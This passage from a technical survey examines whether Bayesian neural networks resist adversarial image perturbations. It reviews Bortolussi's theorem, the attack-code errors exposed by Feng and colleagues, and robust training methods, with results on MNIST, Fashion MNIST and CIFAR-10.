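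An ordinary network in this example has one fixed set of weights. If training leaves w₂ to w₁₀₁ near their random starting values, the attacker can shift its output by about 8 too. Averaging over the posterior removes this weakness, but only for a system that uses the average.

The theorem's other assumptions are also hard to meet. Natural images do not fill a linear subspace, and nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large BNN. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because the training points nearest to x usually influence the prediction there most. They also point out that an attack can still use a tiny gradient if it needs only the gradient's sign, as the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues does.

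### Early experiments

The experiments seemed to confirm the theory. Bortolussi and colleagues attacked networks with 512 hidden units using projected gradient descent (PGD). On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the attack failed on 86.4% of test images for the network trained with HMC, 50.8% for the one trained with variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. On Fashion MNIST, with changes of up to 0.05, it failed on 63.9%, 58.1% and 41.0%, respectively. The HMC network was less accurate than the ordinary one on clean MNIST images (91.4% compared with 98.4%).

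In a larger experiment with more than a thousand BNNs, the more accurate networks tended to be more robust when trained with HMC, but often less robust when trained with variational inference. The averaged gradient also shrank as Bortolussi and colleagues averaged over more sampled networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the average tends to zero, because an average of differing gradients usually shrinks at first even when its limit is not zero.

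They also tried ZOO, an attack that queries the network and estimates the gradient from small differences in its output. BNNs resisted it better than ordinary networks. But if rounding makes the computed outputs flat, such an attack can fail for the same reason as one that uses gradients.

### Stronger attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code behind several claims of robustness and found errors that had weakened the attacks. One error was applying softmax twice. Standard attack software expects class scores and applies softmax itself, but a BNN's averaged output already consists of probabilities. The second softmax turns a probability of 1 among ten classes into 0.23, which distorts the loss the attack uses.

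The networks also produced very large scores. If one score exceeds the rest by more than about 105, the other probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

Another mistake was to follow the average gradient of the networks' losses instead of the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 to the correct class. Lowering the first to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 2.3 but lowers the averaged probability by only 0.005. Lowering the second to 0.2 raises the average loss by 0.75 but lowers the averaged probability by 0.35. Maximizing the average loss therefore favors the first change, which has almost no effect on the decision.

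After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST tests from Carbone and colleagues with pixel changes of up to 0.3. Accuracy under PGD fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.

They then trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction with 40 PGD steps, using ten sampled networks at each step. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean and attacked images. The MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks are small convolutional ones, and the CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s, a standard deeper design. Function-space inference is a newer form of variational inference that works with the distribution over functions.

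| Method | MNIST, clean | Attacked (0.3) | Fashion MNIST, clean | Attacked (0.1) | CIFAR-10, clean | Attacked (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 0.57 | 92.33 | 6.73 | – | – |
| Dropout | 99.39 | 0.52 | 93.04 | 5.37 | 94.12 | 4.23 |
| Variational inference | 99.21 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 5.50 | 94.75 | 5.25 |
| Function-space inference | 99.27 | 0.60 | 92.58 | 5.45 | 93.48 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary network | 99.34 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 8.02 | 93.46 | 4.74 |

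None of the BNNs is meaningfully more robust than the ordinary network. The attacks in the table are stronger than those of Bortolussi and colleagues, but Feng and colleagues found no significant difference for smaller changes either. These results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones, which depended on attacks failing.

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem. They tested finite-width networks with approximate posteriors on real images, and their results show that the theorem's protection does not extend to the kind of BNNs people train in practice. The largest network they could train with HMC had about 100,000 weights, so larger HMC networks remain untested.

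*Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* had already questioned the theorem's practical value in 2020, noting that attacks on BNNs had succeeded despite it. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) still claim robustness to both kinds of attack in the journal version of their paper, but the journal accepted it in March 2024, a month before Feng and colleagues' criticism appeared, so the claim is not a reply to them.

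Because these attacks target the averaged prediction, they give only an upper bound on P_safe. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to measuring P_safe directly by running a single-step attack on each of 100 sampled networks that classify breast tumours. The Gaussian prior gave the lowest fraction of safe outcomes among the priors compared. A single-step attack misses many failures, but the comparison suggests that the choice of prior can affect safety.

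### Uncertainty as a warning

A BNN that misclassifies an altered image could still be useful if its prediction were uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested this on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. Rejecting images at random would score 50%, and rejecting every clean image before any attacked one would score 12.5%.

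They used an attack that first causes a mistake and then lowers the uncertainty. On MNIST, dropout scored 27.3%, variational inference 20.3% and function-space inference 17.5%. These BNNs were more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. HMC scored 60.2% on MNIST, slightly better than chance, but only 41.3% on Fashion MNIST. A better posterior therefore preserved some of the warning signal, but not enough to rely on. An attacker who can alter camera images might also prevent alarms that depend on disagreement between sampled networks, like the one in the driving simulator.

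### Putting the worst case into the likelihood

If random weights do not provide robustness by themselves, training has to aim for it. In their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues replace the usual likelihood of a training label y with

λ · p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) · min over x′ in T of p(y | x′, w),

where T is a small ball around the training input x. They set λ to 0.25, so the worst case counts three times as much as the original image.

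Training evaluates this expression at a fixed w, so ordinary interval propagation can bound the minimum without weight boxes. The bound uses the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest for every rival. If these are 2 for the true class and 1 for each of two rivals, the worst-case probability is at least 0.58. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the original image, the modified likelihood is then about 0.66. For a network with the same 0.9 but a worst case of 0.1, it is 0.30. Over 100 such training images, the posterior odds between the two networks would shift by a factor of about 10³⁴.

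The result need not add up to 1 over the classes, although Wicker and colleagues describe it as a well-defined probability. If there are two classes and the probability of the first ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 over T, the worst cases are 0.3 for the first class and 0.1 for the second, which add up to 0.4. The expression can still serve as a score that favours robust weights, but it isn't an ordinary model of how labels arise. Feng and colleagues make the related objection that training with the modified objective no longer approximates the original posterior.

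Wicker and colleagues certify the averaged prediction of a stored set of sampled networks by bounding each network separately and averaging the bounds. On MNIST, with input changes of up to 0.1, certified accuracy was 0% after either standard training or training on PGD attacks, but as much as 75% after training with interval bounds. Training with interval bounds also gave a certified accuracy of 73% on Fashion MNIST for changes of the same size, and 50% on CIFAR-10 for changes of 1/255. The average radius that a separate verifier could certify roughly doubled.

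Feng and colleagues found the same attack errors in this paper's code. Correcting them lowers HMC's accuracy under attack on Fashion MNIST from 40% to about 6%. The errors do not affect the certified figures, which do not depend on any attack. But the errors may have weakened the networks trained on PGD attacks, in which case the comparison makes interval training look better than it should.

### Modelling the attacker

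Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, replace the worst case with a distribution over attacks, p(x′ | x, w). This can represent uncertainty about the attacker's method or strength. For training, the likelihood becomes

E over x′ of p(y | x′, w).

This average does sum to 1 over the classes. Adversarial training is the limiting case in which the attack has no randomness and the posterior is a single weight vector. In practice, Arce and colleagues maximise a lower bound that averages the logarithm of the probability over attacks, so the algorithm amounts to variational inference on randomly attacked data.

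They also derive a defence for use after training, which infers what the image looked like before the attack. Their simple version averages the predictions for the training images, weighting each by how likely the attacker would be to turn that image into the received one. This requires storing the whole training set. The "online" variant also gives more influence to sampled networks that better explain the received image.

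The table shows results on MNIST when the attacker can move an image by a total distance of 2, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.07. The negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Neg. log-likelihood, clean | Neg. log-likelihood, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
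| Single-step attacks with added noise | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Inferring the original, online | 0.89 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Training on varied attacks preserves clean accuracy and greatly improves robustness to PGD. The comparison with adversarial training is less informative, because that baseline scores only 0.44 even against a single-step attack, the kind it was trained on. None of these figures is a formal guarantee of safety.

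### Whether robust training gives up uncertainty

Training can raise P_safe by moving the posterior towards safer weights or by narrowing it. If training maximised P_safe alone, q could collapse onto one safe weight vector, making P_safe equal to 1. Variational inference discourages this collapse because its objective includes a penalty that grows without limit as a Gaussian q narrows. A robust likelihood can still offset much of that penalty.

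Some narrowing is unavoidable, but it can be small. In the earlier example f^w(x) = wx, the safe weights run from −1.5 to 1.5, and q has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Discarding the unsafe weights raises P_safe from 0.84 to 1 but lowers the standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.40.

Narrowing can also be justified. In the example with 101 inputs, robust training would push w₂ to w₁₀₁ towards zero. This removes uncertainty that the data could not resolve, but the designer has added the information that small changes to those inputs should not matter. Narrowing is harmful when it also removes uncertainty about things the safety requirement does not cover, such as predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

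The evidence is limited. According to Feng and colleagues, Doan and colleagues observed in 2022 that direct adversarial training of a BNN might make its posterior collapse, and proposed a different training objective. Wicker and colleagues reported a more favourable result in 2021. After robust training on MNIST, their BNNs were more uncertain about images of clothing but still confident about digits.

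However, Wicker and colleagues' uncertainty formula averages the entropy of each sampled network's prediction, so it does not measure disagreement between networks. The measure is zero if half the networks give one class a probability of 1 and the other half give another class a probability of 1. It takes its highest value for two classes when every network gives both a probability of 0.5, even though the predictions are identical. A posterior that had collapsed to a single network with uncertain predictions would score well, so the experiment cannot rule out a collapse.

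When Arce and colleagues attacked images of digits and clothing and discarded the more uncertain half, BNNs trained on varied attacks had the highest accuracy, which suggests that their uncertainty estimates remained useful. The results on clean data are mixed. On a wine quality dataset, training on a mixture of attacks slightly lowered the negative log-likelihood, from 1.16 to 1.12. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, it raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.64 to 1.50, while the typical error barely changed, from 2.32 to 2.27. Robust training can therefore damage a BNN's uncertainty estimates without a visible loss of accuracy, though the negative log-likelihood alone does not show whether the BNN has become overconfident or too cautious.
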